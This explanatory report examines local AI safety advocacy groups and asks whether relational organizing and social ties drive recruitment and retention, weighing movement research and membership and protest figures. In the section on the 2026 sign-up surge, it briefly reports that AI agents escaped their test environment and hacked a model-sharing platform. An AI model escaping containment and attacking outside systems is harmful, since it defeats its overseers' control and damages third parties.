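# Local AI Safety Groups and Relational Organizing: Do Social Ties Keep People Engaged?

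## What are local AI safety groups, and what does relational organizing mean?

A local AI safety group is a set of people in one town, city or campus who meet and act together on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some are chapters, which formally belong to a larger organization and use its name. Others are student societies, discussion circles or a few friends with a group chat. Many depend on unpaid volunteers, so their organizers have to find people and keep them involved after the initial enthusiasm fades, as unions, churches and political campaigns had to do long before them. A common approach is relational organizing, which means recruiting and developing participants through personal relationships, both those they already have and those the group builds.

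Many of the groups worry that AI companies will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them. PauseAI, an international movement with volunteers in dozens of cities, advises its organizers to present human disempowerment or extinction as a possible outcome. It demands a global moratorium on the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, to give researchers time to work out how to make them safe. It also suggests that organizers adapt their pitch to the audience, talking to labour groups about automation, to climate groups about the energy that AI training consumes, and to professors about "dangerous and unethical misuses" of AI, with no mention of extinction. Volunteers in the same chapter may therefore have joined to support rather different causes.

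### Three kinds of local group

Advocacy chapters try to change what politicians and the public do about AI. In a sample plan from PauseAI, a local organizer tries to persuade a US representative and senators to support a moratorium treaty. The plan sets targets of ten newspaper pieces, fifty phone calls and fifty letters from constituents. It also includes public events and meetings at congressional offices.

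Training groups, on campuses and in cities, prepare people for work in AI safety research or policy. Their organizers call this field-building, and some especially want experienced professionals to found new groups because they attract others with similar experience. Retention (the share of people active at one time who are still active at a stated later time) is an awkward measure for these groups, because a student who finishes a course and moves away for a research job counts as a loss even though the organizers hoped for that outcome.

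Other local groups are social and discussion meetups. In autumn 2026, a reporter for Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* attended one, a Sunday picnic that drew a couple of dozen people over the afternoon. The organizer, Dony Christie, chose a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, hoping that people from the two companies might meet there and work out a deal. One guest thought safety was an engineering problem, though she also supported international cooperation to slow the AI race. Another, who had spent more than a month protesting in front of OpenAI, wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. A third favoured heavy regulation and legal liability for the companies. People can belong to a meetup like this without agreeing on a demand, but an advocacy chapter couldn't go long without that agreement.

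These kinds of groups overlap in practice. PauseAI tells chapter organizers to hold potlucks and game nights, and to recruit from AI safety discussion groups and local chapters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. But any figure for "active" members depends on the kind of group, since one may count people who lobby Congress and another may count people who came to a picnic.

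### Two meanings of relational organizing

The older meaning comes from American community organizing. Saul Alinsky, who founded the Industrial Areas Foundation (IAF) in Chicago, took much of his method from electoral politics and John L. Lewis's union drives, where success depended on turning out large numbers of people. Chambers and Cowan's *Roots for Radicals* sums up that method as "pick a target, mobilize, and hit it." Edward Chambers, who succeeded Alinsky, came to think this order should be reversed. After 250 or 300 individual conversations in the 1950s, in Chicago neighbourhoods where black families were moving into white areas, he decided he had stumbled on a tool Alinsky had missed. Some of the conversations were unfriendly. In 1959 he made his case in the kitchen of a man determined to keep black families out, with a bottle of whiskey and a pistol on the table.

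The tool was the one-to-one meeting, a planned conversation in which an organizer learns a person's motives and looks for a next step. Under Chambers's strict rules, the meeting lasts thirty to thirty-five minutes, the organizer mostly listens, and nobody sells an issue or a membership. The organizer looks for talent rather than friends, and meets only leaders, by which Chambers means people who can bring others with them. To found United Power in metropolitan Chicago, organizers and early leaders held 9,000 to 9,500 such meetings between 1995 and 1997, or around ninety a week. Chambers counts about a quarter of them as duds.

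Christens (2010), in *Public Relationship Building in Grassroots Community Organizing*, gives a more detached account, based on more than seven years of work with nine local groups in seven states. The organizer briefly introduces the group, asks about the other person's past, present situation and hopes, and finishes by asking who else would be worth meeting. Each conversation creates a new tie and draws on some of the other person's existing ones. Organizers in this tradition call the result a public relationship, in which people expect each other to keep promises and come to trust each other by acting together. It need not be intimate or forgiving. Young members often preferred something looser, which one described to the researchers as building a friendship.

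AI groups have adopted the one-to-one meeting, but they use it somewhat differently from the IAF. PauseAI asks organizers to meet new volunteers individually, find out why they came, and pitch them a role that suits their interests. The cause is already settled before they meet. In the IAF, people talk first, and the campaign grows out of what they turn out to care about, often something on their own street. Evidence that one-to-one meetings work for the IAF therefore may not fully apply to AI groups.

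Ella Baker worked in another branch of the same tradition. Payne's *Ella Baker and Models of Social Change* (1989) describes how, in the 1940s, she spent about half of each year travelling the American South to recruit members and start branches for the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organization. She complained that its leaders prized membership totals (400,000 by one count) but gave members nothing meaningful to do. She kept the contacts she made on those travels after she left the job. In 1960 she persuaded another civil rights body to sponsor the student meeting that led to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). When SNCC's Bob Moses first went to Mississippi, she sent him to Amzie Moore, an activist she had met years before. Payne traces much of what happened in the state over the next four years to that introduction. According to SNCC Digital Gateway's *Organizing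 Tradition*, local leaders like Moore let the young organizers into their own networks, and housed, fed and protected them.

Baker wanted groups to develop many leaders rather than gather around one. As Payne explains her view, a rally that nobody attended could still be a success if the people who planned it had learned how to organize and grown closer in the process. Inouye (2021), in *Starting with People Where They Are*, argues that Baker's method followed from her ideology of radical democracy and was not a neutral technique that would suit any cause.

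Marshall Ganz, who teaches at Harvard, turned much of this craft into a curriculum. The ACLU of Northern California's *Organizers Handbook* presents his framework as five practices: telling stories, building relationships, structuring teams, strategizing and acting. The five organizing ideas in *People, Power, Change* (Ganz, 2024) are nearly the same. Because relationships are one of five elements, if a group adopts the whole framework and thrives, it is hard to know how much the relationships contributed.

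American election campaigns use the term more narrowly. Joe Biden's 2020 campaign gave volunteers a toolkit, which MIT Technology Review's *Trump's data-hungry, invasive app is a voter surveillance tool of extraordinary scope* (2020) quotes, defining relational organizing as using their "existing networks and relationships" to support the candidate. Volunteers downloaded an app and shared their contact lists, which the system checked against the party's voter files. Biden's 2024 campaign used relational organizing again. Rob Flaherty, one of its deputy managers, explained in NPR's *It's easy to tune out politics. Biden's campaign is using an app* (2024) that voters had tuned out and had little trust in institutions, but still trusted friends and family. An organizer who worked on Pete Buttigieg's relational programme for the Iowa caucuses told Campaigner, in *Shifting from cold outreach to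 relational organizing*, that people who equate the practice with apps are mistaken, and that it may well work better without one.

So organizers build new relationships in one tradition, while supporters draw on their existing ones in the other. People often blur the two. MoveOn's *Organizing 101*, a training series from the American progressive campaign group, first defines relational organizing as working through friends, family and coworkers. It then distinguishes "relational mobilizing", such as getting supporters to remind three friends to vote, from relational organizing, which it now uses to mean one-to-one conversations, house meetings and leadership roles.

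### Mobilizing and organizing

MoveOn's second distinction resembles the one that political scientist Hahrie Han draws between mobilizing and organizing. Mobilizing means getting many people to take a single action without developing them further. Organizing means developing people's skills, relationships and responsibility so that they act repeatedly and bring in others. In Scholars Strategy Network's *Organizing for Leadership* (2021), Han illustrates the difference with two environmental groups that both wanted letters in local newspapers. One gave supporters a ready-made letter, and they only had to add a name, pick a paper and click. The other paired each volunteer with someone else in the same community, and the two wrote a letter together. The first method takes less effort to produce letters, but the second group wanted to build relationships between volunteers.

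Han found that the organizations most successful at sustaining activism both mobilized and organized. They mobilized to build a long list of possible activists, and organized to draw some of them into deeper work. Organizations that did only one got either breadth from mobilizing or depth from organizing, but not both. People who borrow Han's terms sometimes treat mobilizing as inferior, but she does not. Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists* gives her definition of mobilizing as activating "people already motivated for action", which any group that wants scale needs to do. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a post for effective altruist organizers, has already brought her distinction to people close to the AI groups.

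A PauseAI teach-in is an example of mobilizing. Members of the public hear a talk on AI risk, then write to their representative by hand, using envelopes and stamps from the chapter. Their letters still count if they never return. The same chapter is organizing when someone sits down with a newcomer, learns what she likes doing, and agrees with her that she will become its "coalition builder", who speaks at other groups' meetings and recruits there. A teach-in can also involve organizing, since the volunteer who plans it learns how to run the next one.

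### Three claims, and the trouble with proving them

Enthusiasm for relational organizing usually rests on three claims: that social ties bring people in, that they keep people in, and that a group can create them on purpose. One of these can be true without the others. A man may join because his sister did and lose interest within a month. A group of close friends may stay together for years without knowing how to make a stranger feel the same attachment. An AI safety group starting in a new city with almost no members depends most on the third claim.

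Social ties can be strong, with close and frequent contact, or weak, with distant or occasional contact. A campaign app can draw on both, since a phone's contact list may include siblings and former colleagues. A single one-to-one meeting creates a weak tie at best, and only repeated work together is likely to strengthen it. Weak ties are still useful for recruitment, because close friends tend to know the same people, while an acquaintance may know people the group hasn't reached.

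All three claims are hard to prove because of the selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins them rather than from what the groups do. In recruitment, for example, PauseAI tells organizers that their best volunteers will often be people they already know, but adds that part of this is "simply due to shared interests". Someone who worries about AI probably has friends who worry about it too. Some of those friends would have joined anyway after hearing a podcast or reading a news story, and the organizer will naturally have asked the ones most likely to say yes. A survey in which most members say a friend brought them in therefore can't separate the friend's influence from the interests they already shared. It also leaves out everyone who got the same invitation and said no.

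One difficulty in showing that social ties keep people engaged is that staying engaged may also create the ties. Han holds that people remain active less out of commitment to an issue than out of commitment to each other. She describes an Obama campaign volunteer who thought of dropping out when her husband began chemotherapy but could not let her team down, so the team moved its work to her house. Her experience may well be typical. But people who care most about a cause also stay longest, which gives them the most time to make friends, so interviews with committed members will find friendships whether or not those friendships kept them involved. The same caution applies to Christens, whose interviewees were local leaders that staff had picked for their depth of experience.

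McKenna (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and the Purple Line*, tracked 41,625 participants in 18 American civic organizations and found that 70 percent attended only one event. Of those whose first event was an organizing one, 33.1 percent returned, compared with 26.0 percent of those who started at a mobilizing event. The gap appeared in 12 of 14 organizations, so it is probably not due to one good chapter. Even in a sample this large, though, the same gap would appear if organizing events had no effect and merely attracted keener people. Someone who gives up an evening for a planning meeting has already shown more interest than someone who joins a rally.

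Selection between chapters complicates the claim that groups can create ties on purpose. A chapter that holds many one-to-one meetings may have a gifted leader, or may be in a city with many sympathetic people who have free evenings. Han tried to address this in her 2014 book. She told Good Authority that she chose pairs of chapters in two national organizations. The chapters in each pair worked on the same issue, in similar communities, with similar recruits, but one was better at engaging people, and she looked for what it did differently. She combined this fieldwork with surveys and experiments, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *About Hahrie's Work*. Matching chapters is better than comparing whichever ones are available, but researchers can match only on what they can observe, and a leader's talent is hard to observe except through its results.

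Random assignment is a better way to separate the effect of contact between friends from their similarity. In *Turnout Nation*, Green and McClellan (2020) worked with 43 "captains" in four states before local elections in November 2019. Each captain had a list of voters who were their friends, relatives, acquaintances and neighbours. The researchers randomly split each list in half, and the captain contacted only one half. Because both halves came from the same social circle, resemblance between friends could not explain a difference in turnout. The study does not show whether a call from a friend works better than one from a stranger, and voting once is very different from volunteering for a year.

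An AI safety chapter could borrow the method by randomly choosing which newcomers get a one-to-one meeting, then counting how many in each group are still active six months later. Several chapters would have to pool their results, because one chapter would have too few newcomers. With twenty in each group, even a doubling of retention from 30 to 60 percent would miss the usual standard of statistical significance at least half the time.

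## Who organizes locally on AI risk, and how many people take part?

PauseAI is probably best placed to pool newcomers from several chapters, because it had groups in 17 countries by October 2026. Other organizations have formed since 2024, and some disagree with PauseAI about tactics or about which harms matter most. Their sizes are hard to compare because some report volunteer applications, others report members, and journalists mostly count people at protests.

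### PauseAI's growth from a Discord server

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, started PauseAI in 2023 with a server on Discord, an online chat platform. The first members joined online and held a weekly call. A few began working alone in their own countries, handing out flyers or writing to politicians, and some of these efforts grew into national chapters. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, interviewed Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, about its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Only Miller and the organizer, Alistair Stewart, attended.

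PauseAI UK ran the movement's first training conference, PauseCon, in London in June 2025, and about 60 volunteers from around the world came. A second one, in Brussels in February 2026, drew about 80 people from 15 countries. PauseAI reports that some of them founded a Belgian chapter within weeks and that the German chapter gained another full-time organizer. The conference may well have helped, though people who travel abroad for a weekend of workshops are probably already keen.

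Until December 2025, a leadership team of around twenty people shaped PauseAI's direction, with different members attending each meeting. A small paid staff then took over, led by Maxime Fournes, a former deep learning engineer who had built the French chapter. PauseAI also became a federation. Chapters run their own work and increasingly raise their own money, but they must accept a common mission, public positions and a code of conduct. The global organization can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. All the chapters ask for a pause under a binding international treaty. PauseAI UK wants that treaty to create an agency that would decide when developers can safely build more powerful systems.

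Local groups operate under the national chapters. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a first event with people in a new city, then travels there to help them hand out flyers. The new group joins a monthly call with the others. British organizers wait until a city has enough enthusiastic volunteers, then ask them to give a standard talk, lobby local politicians and bring people to protests. The French chapter is the most developed. In mid-2026 it had more than a hundred paying members, its own employees and ten local groups founded since December. Even if every paying member belonged to one of those ten groups, the groups would average only a little over ten paying members each.

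For most of this period PauseAI had no way to count participation. It got its first real figures in 2026 from a tool that lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute. The federation's first joint campaign, which involved twelve chapters, produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries. This is mobilizing in Han's sense, and the number of emails is little evidence of how many people did anything else.

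PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name and its call for a pause, but it is a separate organization that works with the other chapters only informally. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads it. New local groups are still forming in the US too. PauseAI Boise, in Idaho, scheduled its first protest for 24 October 2026, with two hours of speeches, flyers and signature-gathering in a park. In Boise State Public Radio's *PauseAI Now* (2026), the organizers invited people to "meet your fellow PauseAI volunteers", so some of the volunteers had probably never met in person.

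### Groups with other demands and tactics

According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance and direct action. PauseAI did not allow these tactics, so they founded Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI wants the US government to close OpenAI and permanently ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches humans across most tasks. In mid-2025 it met every Wednesday in a San Francisco bar. Its protests can involve very few people. Transformer reports that police arrested three protesters who blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. Arrest counts are a poor measure of membership, though, because many supporters will never risk arrest.

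Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. A Guardian report of October 2026, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted, dates the launch to January, perhaps because the group went public then. Pull the Plug is mainly concerned with the harms AI already causes. Its organizers write in *About Us* that they are not against technology or AI. They want the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI.

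The Guardian put Pull the Plug's membership at about 300, mostly people between 20 and 40. Some had been active in Extinction Rebellion or Just Stop Oil, another climate group, so they brought experience of direct action and perhaps friendships from earlier campaigns. By contrast, a large fraction of PauseAI UK's members had never done any grassroots advocacy, so PauseAI UK may have to build relationships that some Pull the Plug members already had. Pull the Plug also tries to build new relationships. Its *Let People Control AI* advertised a London local group meeting for 2 December 2026, where people would make placards and eat together before a national march three days later.

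In the United States, Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director in August. Humans in Control uses the snowflake model, in which organizers train volunteer leaders to recruit and lead their own teams. Its ultimate goal is an international agreement that would bar anyone from developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that humans can control it. Its nearer goal is to get the winner of the 2028 presidential election to act on AI, so it concentrates on states that vote early in the primaries. The organization had formed its first teams by autumn 2026, but its leaders thought it was too early to judge whether volunteers would stay. Their announcement of these plans includes no membership figure.

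Humans in Control asked volunteers across the country to give a public presentation on AI risks on 14 November 2026, a day of action it called "AI Reality Check". A notice from New Hampshire's public radio network, NHPR's *AI Reality Check*, advertised a short, plain-language talk with audience participation and practical ways to act. Humans in Control does not appear to have published how many events took place or how many people came.

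Even less is known about Stop the AI Race, whose founding date and size are unclear. It was one of 22 partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* on 20 October 2026, along with Humans in Control, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, but the partner list doesn't show how many people each group brought.

Total attendance at the walkout would be hard to count. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* covered events in three Colorado cities. In Golden, an environmental engineering student organized a walkout at the Colorado School of Mines. Students gave speeches and made posters there before going to the rally in Denver, so adding up attendance by city would count them twice.

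### Student and city groups

Student societies and city meetups were founded at different times and have different structures and demands. Many belong to no larger organization that would collect figures from them, so often the only available number is attendance at a single event. Attendance can vary widely even for the same event. The AI Safety Awareness Project runs free public workshops for people with no technical background. The event page for one session of its workshop *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* lists 67 people as having gone, while the page for the same workshop in Huntsville, Alabama, lists four.

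Publicity, the size of the city or the organizer's existing contacts could explain the difference in attendance. Four people would be too few for a group planning a march, but a discussion circle can manage with four if they keep coming back. A meeting of 67 strangers may not lead to a lasting group.

### Counting the London march

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK called it the largest protest to date that focused only on AI and estimated that about 300 people took part. Transformer also put the peak at about 300 and reported Pull the Plug's count of 500 for the whole day, which included a closing assembly where people discussed their fears about AI in small groups.

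The assembly can't account for much of that difference. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* reports that dozens of people attended it in a church hall in Bloomsbury, and many of them had presumably marched as well. Most of the other 200 would have to be people who joined for part of the route, which is plausible on a Saturday in central London, but 300 is the safer figure. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer who marched wrote of "thousands" in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026). Neither main organizer claimed anything close to that, and organizers have little reason to undercount their own march.

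Even 300 overstates PauseAI's own turnout. PauseAI UK believes the two groups had equal numbers on the march, which would mean about 150 each. The marchers shared a wish to slow AI down but had different reasons for coming. Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators who were angry that AI companies were scraping artists' work, and a computing graduate who joked that he "wouldn't like to promote the extinction of humanity". Many others talked about data centres and water.

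PauseAI UK argues that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months. A commenter on its post was sceptical because turnout was about the same in November 2023 and May 2024, and surprisingly low in February 2025. The commenter also objected to using all 300 marchers as the latest data point when half of them had come with another group. These objections seem right. Attendance has clearly grown, but there is not enough data to establish an exponential trend because there have been so few protests and the biggest was a joint event.

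On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK organized another march, from the BBC's offices to Downing Street. If attendance doubles every seven months, the march should have drawn about 720 people, or about 360 if the trend starts from PauseAI's half of the February crowd. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the turnout at "hundreds", which fits either number. In Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, three marchers, aged 24, 33 and 60, gave their reasons for marching, and all feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Three people are too few to represent the crowd, but their answers were much closer to PauseAI's message than many of those given in February.

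### The surge of August and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week, according to the Guardian report posted on Formosa Deportiva. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and 681 people signed up that week. Srednja.hr's Croatian article *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits the same figures to the Guardian.

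These numbers are consistent with PauseAI's own. In mid-2026 about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month, or a little under 50 a week, which matches the starting rate implied by the doubling the Guardian reported. At that rate, 681 applications would have taken more than three months to arrive. Foot reported a far larger surge in Britain, with "tens of thousands" signing up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, but gave no source. If that figure has any basis, it must refer to something much easier than applying to volunteer, such as signing a petition.

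A surge like this looks like the result of a moral shock, an event or piece of news so disturbing that people join a cause without knowing anyone in it. It also fits the expectations of PauseAI UK's organizers, who think AI progress will be the main driver of their growth and count on PauseAI's name and search ranking to bring worried people to them. Miller noticed the change in mood when he handed out flyers outside Brixton tube station in south London. People came up to talk to him every few minutes, and he called it the easiest flyering the group had ever done.

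But the weekly totals don't record how people found PauseAI. It held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of Coxon's warning, and some of the 681 may have signed up because they passed one, or because a friend went. News and personal contact can also influence the same person at different stages. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, joined Pull the Plug after a summer of growing alarm about the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. For her first direct action, she disrupted a tech industry dinner in London with three other members, one of them a former climate protester, after they planned it together in a bar. The news seems to have led Emma to join, though being with more experienced people may have made it easier for her to act.

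Some of the new interest went to organizations that predate concerns about AI. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity known for defending green belt land, grew its supporter list from 400 to 4,000 as people objected to data centres. That increase is larger than Pull the Plug's entire membership, though the charity's supporters may have no interest in a global pause.

In November, after months of alarming news, protests outside Anthropic and the Nasdaq stock exchange were still fairly small. El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو تزامناً مع طرح أنثروبيك المالي الضخم* (2026) reported about 30 protesters in New York on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and about 90 in San Francisco. Africanews' *US* reported that the San Francisco protesters carried signs against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade their own abilities.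 Turnout doesn't show whether PauseAI's September recruits stayed involved, because the protests took place on a Thursday and drew people with various causes.

### What the figures count

None of these organizations' figures is a count of active volunteers, meaning people who have taken part in a group's work within a stated recent period. PauseAI's applications are sign-ups, and some applicants will never attend anything. Joining Pull the Plug may also involve a different commitment from becoming a paid member of PauseAI France.

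| Organization or event | Figure | Date | What it counts | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | About 200 a month | Mid-2026 | Applications to volunteer | PauseAI |
| PauseAI | About 100 a week, then 681 in one week | August and September 2026 | Volunteer sign-ups | Guardian, via Formosa Deportiva |
| PauseAI France | More than 100 | Mid-2026 | Paying members | PauseAI |
| PauseAI France | 10 | December 2025 to mid-2026 | New local groups | PauseAI |
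| Pull the Plug | About 300 | October 2026 | Members | Guardian, via Formosa Deportiva |
| London march | About 300 | 28 February 2026 | Marchers, including Pull the Plug's | PauseAI UK |
| London march and assembly | 500 | 28 February 2026 | Everyone who came during the day | Pull the Plug, in Transformer |
| London march | "Hundreds" | 21 November 2026 | Marchers | A News |

Adding these figures together would count some people several times. For example, a Parisian could have applied to volunteer in June, become a paying member in July and joined a protest in September. The two figures of 300 also measure different things. One is turnout at the February march, where only about half the marchers came with Pull the Plug, and the other is Pull the Plug's membership eight months later.

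For a local organizer, the number of newcomers each week may matter more than any total. Fifty applications a week across 17 countries is about three per country, and a country like France has at least ten local groups to share them. The applications are surely spread unevenly, and an organizer in a smaller city could easily wait weeks for one new person. In the week of Coxon's warning, the average rose to 40 per country. Chambers allowed half an hour for a one-to-one meeting, so meeting all of that week's newcomers would take an average of twenty hours per country.

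## Do people join because someone they know asks them?

PauseAI believes they usually do. In a mid-2026 funding appeal, it argued that movements recruit mostly through existing relationships, and that people are far more likely to join when someone they trust has already joined. It thought this was especially true of demanding kinds of participation, while smaller actions could spread through publicity and weak ties. In its guide for local organizers, PauseAI writes that personal contact "works best to move people to action", and recommends inviting friends to something specific, such as a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening.

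PauseAI's history doesn't fit very well with the claim that people join because someone they know asks them. It recruited its first members online, and most of its early volunteers were new to organizing and advocacy, so they probably had few activist friends to bring them in. Maxime Fournes recalls spending about six months working out where he could have the most impact before he settled on PauseAI, and he doesn't mention anyone asking him to join.

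The research is also more mixed than the appeal suggests. PauseAI cites three studies for its claim about recruitment, all published between 1980 and 1993, and two of them are about the same civil rights project. It leaves out research on movements that recruited many strangers, and mentions only in a note that some ties discourage people from joining.

### What members say about how they joined

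The oldest of the three is *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), by the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson. They asked how recruits had first come into contact with a movement, whereas many earlier scholars had looked to psychology to explain what kind of person would be discontented enough to join. They compared existing studies of religious and political groups, and added their own research on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement then growing in the United States. In most of these groups, the majority of members had joined through a friend, a relative or someone else they already knew.

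Hare Krishna was the main exception, since it recruited many strangers in public places. Snow and his colleagues thought this was because it asked members to give up their former lives. A convert who moves into a temple and stops seeing old friends can't easily recruit them. Members of AI safety groups keep their jobs and friends, so by this reasoning these groups should be able to grow through members' existing ties.

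But a survey of members leaves out everyone who said no, so it can't show that friends recruit better than strangers do. Suppose a chapter has 100 members, of whom 70 joined because a friend asked them and 30 joined after hearing a public talk. If the members had asked 1,400 friends and 200 people had heard the talks, then 5 percent of the friends joined, compared with 15 percent of the audience, and the chapter would have grown faster by giving more talks.

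Members can also forget the influence of people they know. A woman who joined after seeing an advertisement may not remember that a colleague had mentioned the group months earlier, and she might have ignored the advertisement otherwise.

Even recent studies rarely compare protesters with people who stayed at home. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), a study of a national climate demonstration, attributes this to the difficulty of surveying people both before and after a protest. Researchers can hand questionnaires to a crowd, but to survey people who nearly came, they need to identify potential participants in advance.

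Stefaan Walgrave told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it was well established that people are far more likely to join a cause if someone they know asks them, but that most studies had looked only at the people being asked. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) instead examines who asks whom, using surveys of more than 7,000 participants in 48 European demonstrations. This is useful because a friend who never mentions a protest can't recruit anyone to it. But everyone surveyed had attended a demonstration, so the sample excludes people who were asked and declined.

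### Who went to Mississippi

Doug McAdam avoided this problem in *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), a study of Freedom Summer. In that 1964 project, SNCC and other civil rights groups brought volunteers, mostly white students from outside the South, to Mississippi to register black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was dangerous, and Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers in June while many of the volunteers were still training in Ohio.

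Because the organizers had kept the application forms, McAdam could compare 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 241 who applied but never went. The no-shows had all wanted to go at some point. The main differences he found were that those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and stronger ties to other participants.

This is much better evidence than a survey of members because it includes people who did not take part. Before the summer, applicants had listed people they wanted the project to keep informed about their activities, and McAdam looked for other applicants among those names. So the friendships he counted can't have resulted from spending the summer together.

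PauseAI also concludes that the two groups differed in ties and experience, but not in strength of conviction. McAdam makes a similar point in his later book, *Freedom Summer*. In a passage quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages*, he writes that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed" to the project than the no-shows, but that their close ties to it had put them in a better position to act on their commitment.

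Conviction may still matter for recruitment in general. Everyone in the comparison had volunteered to spend a summer in Mississippi at considerable risk, and people who cared only slightly about civil rights had never applied. The applicants therefore differed little in conviction, so it couldn't explain much of the difference in what they did. Belief is also important in McAdam's own model, in which intense identification with a movement's values disposes people to take part, and their past activism and networks then lead them to act on it.

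The study also didn't measure how the 961 people came to apply. Some may have heard a speaker on campus, and others may have had a roommate who was going. McAdam's data do help explain why some people who sign up then turn up and others don't. AI groups also have sign-ups who may not turn up, so this may be the most useful of the three studies for them, although PauseAI cites it for a broader claim.

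McAdam's comparison reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it, so even at that stage the effect of friendship is hard to isolate. A student who had already spent two years in civil rights groups would have had more friends among the participants, more experience and probably a better idea of what Mississippi would be like. Friends at the same university may also have had similar amounts of money and similar plans for the summer.

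Friends may also have mattered more in Freedom Summer than they would elsewhere because it was dangerous. McAdam distinguishes an activity's risk, meaning the danger people expect from it, from the time, money and energy it takes. Freedom Summer was both risky and demanding. Handing out flyers for PauseAI is neither, apart from some embarrassment. Running a chapter for a year carries little risk but takes a great deal of time, while blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices takes one morning and can lead to arrest. McAdam's findings probably apply better to these two activities than to handing out flyers. In a much more extreme case, Donatella della Porta studied 1,200 Italian left-wing terrorists and found that people were more likely to go underground if they already belonged to networks prone to violence.

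### When friends disagree

McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen studied the same applicants in *Specifying the Relationship Between Social Ties and Activism* (1993). They objected that researchers had counted people's ties to a movement but ignored their other ties. A student who wanted to go to Mississippi might have had a friend who was going, a mother who begged her not to, and a boyfriend who expected to spend the summer with her. Counting only the friend would have made her seem very likely to go.

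McAdam and Paulsen concluded that a tie encourages activism only if it strengthens an identity that matters to the person and helps connect that identity with the movement. For example, a Christian student might go to Mississippi because friends at church treated the project as a duty of their faith. A friend who was going but had no connection to anything the student cared about would have had less influence.

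PauseAI mentions this finding in a note to its appeal and concludes that joining depends on the balance between encouraging ties and discouraging ones, such as colleagues who find AI risk embarrassing. It hopes that local groups can make caring about AI risk feel ordinary, and that its mainstream image will make joining less socially awkward. This seems sensible, but simply counting the ties on each side may be misleading, since one worried spouse can outweigh several enthusiastic acquaintances.

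Social ties that discourage people from joining could be a particular problem for AI safety groups because the people who know most about AI often work with people who build it. An engineer in San Francisco may agree with PauseAI but not want her former classmates at OpenAI to see her protesting outside their office. PauseAI says that at the time of its first training conference, some newer volunteers felt awkward even talking to their families about AI risk. These volunteers were not yet ready to recruit their families and friends.

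The strength of a tie may matter less than what the two people have in common. Chaeyoon Lim (2008) found little evidence that strong ties are better than weak ones for recruiting activists, according to a summary in the reading list for *Soc 924*, a social movements course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Contacts made through civic associations were better than other contacts at recruiting people to protests. Neighbours were better at recruiting people to community work, but not to other activities. Lim concluded that influence depends on the content of a relationship and on shared identity.

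If Lim is right, a chapter organizer might have more success asking an acquaintance from a climate group than a brother who has never been to a protest. PauseAI recommends approaching environmental groups, labour organizations and other advocacy groups because their members are already motivated and used to volunteering. That advice fits the evidence at least as well as PauseAI's suggestion to start with friends, classmates and coworkers.

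People who belong to a network can also be less likely to protest. In *Who Joined the Sit-Ins and Why*, Biggs analysed a 1962 survey of 255 students at black colleges in the American South, some of whom had joined the sit-ins against segregation. Students who often went to church were less likely to have joined, even though many historians have seen black churches as a base of the civil rights movement. Having activist ministers nearby, however, made protest more likely. Whether churchgoing led students to join a sit-in may have depended on what the people they met at church thought of sit-ins.

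Biggs also found that the protesters had stronger grievances and viewed race relations especially negatively. This differs from the Freedom Summer result, probably in part because his sample wasn't limited to people who had already volunteered. However, the grievances may not have come before the protests. The sit-ins began in 1960, two years before the survey, and a student attacked by a crowd at a lunch counter might well have come away with a worse opinion of race relations.

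### Four steps from sympathy to attendance

These disagreements are easier to understand if joining is a series of steps, as Klandermans and Oegema proposed in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987). They studied the Dutch peace movement as it prepared a mass demonstration against nuclear missiles. In their account, a person must first sympathize with the movement, then be reached by an attempt to mobilize people, then want to go, and finally overcome any obstacles, such as a work shift or a sick child.

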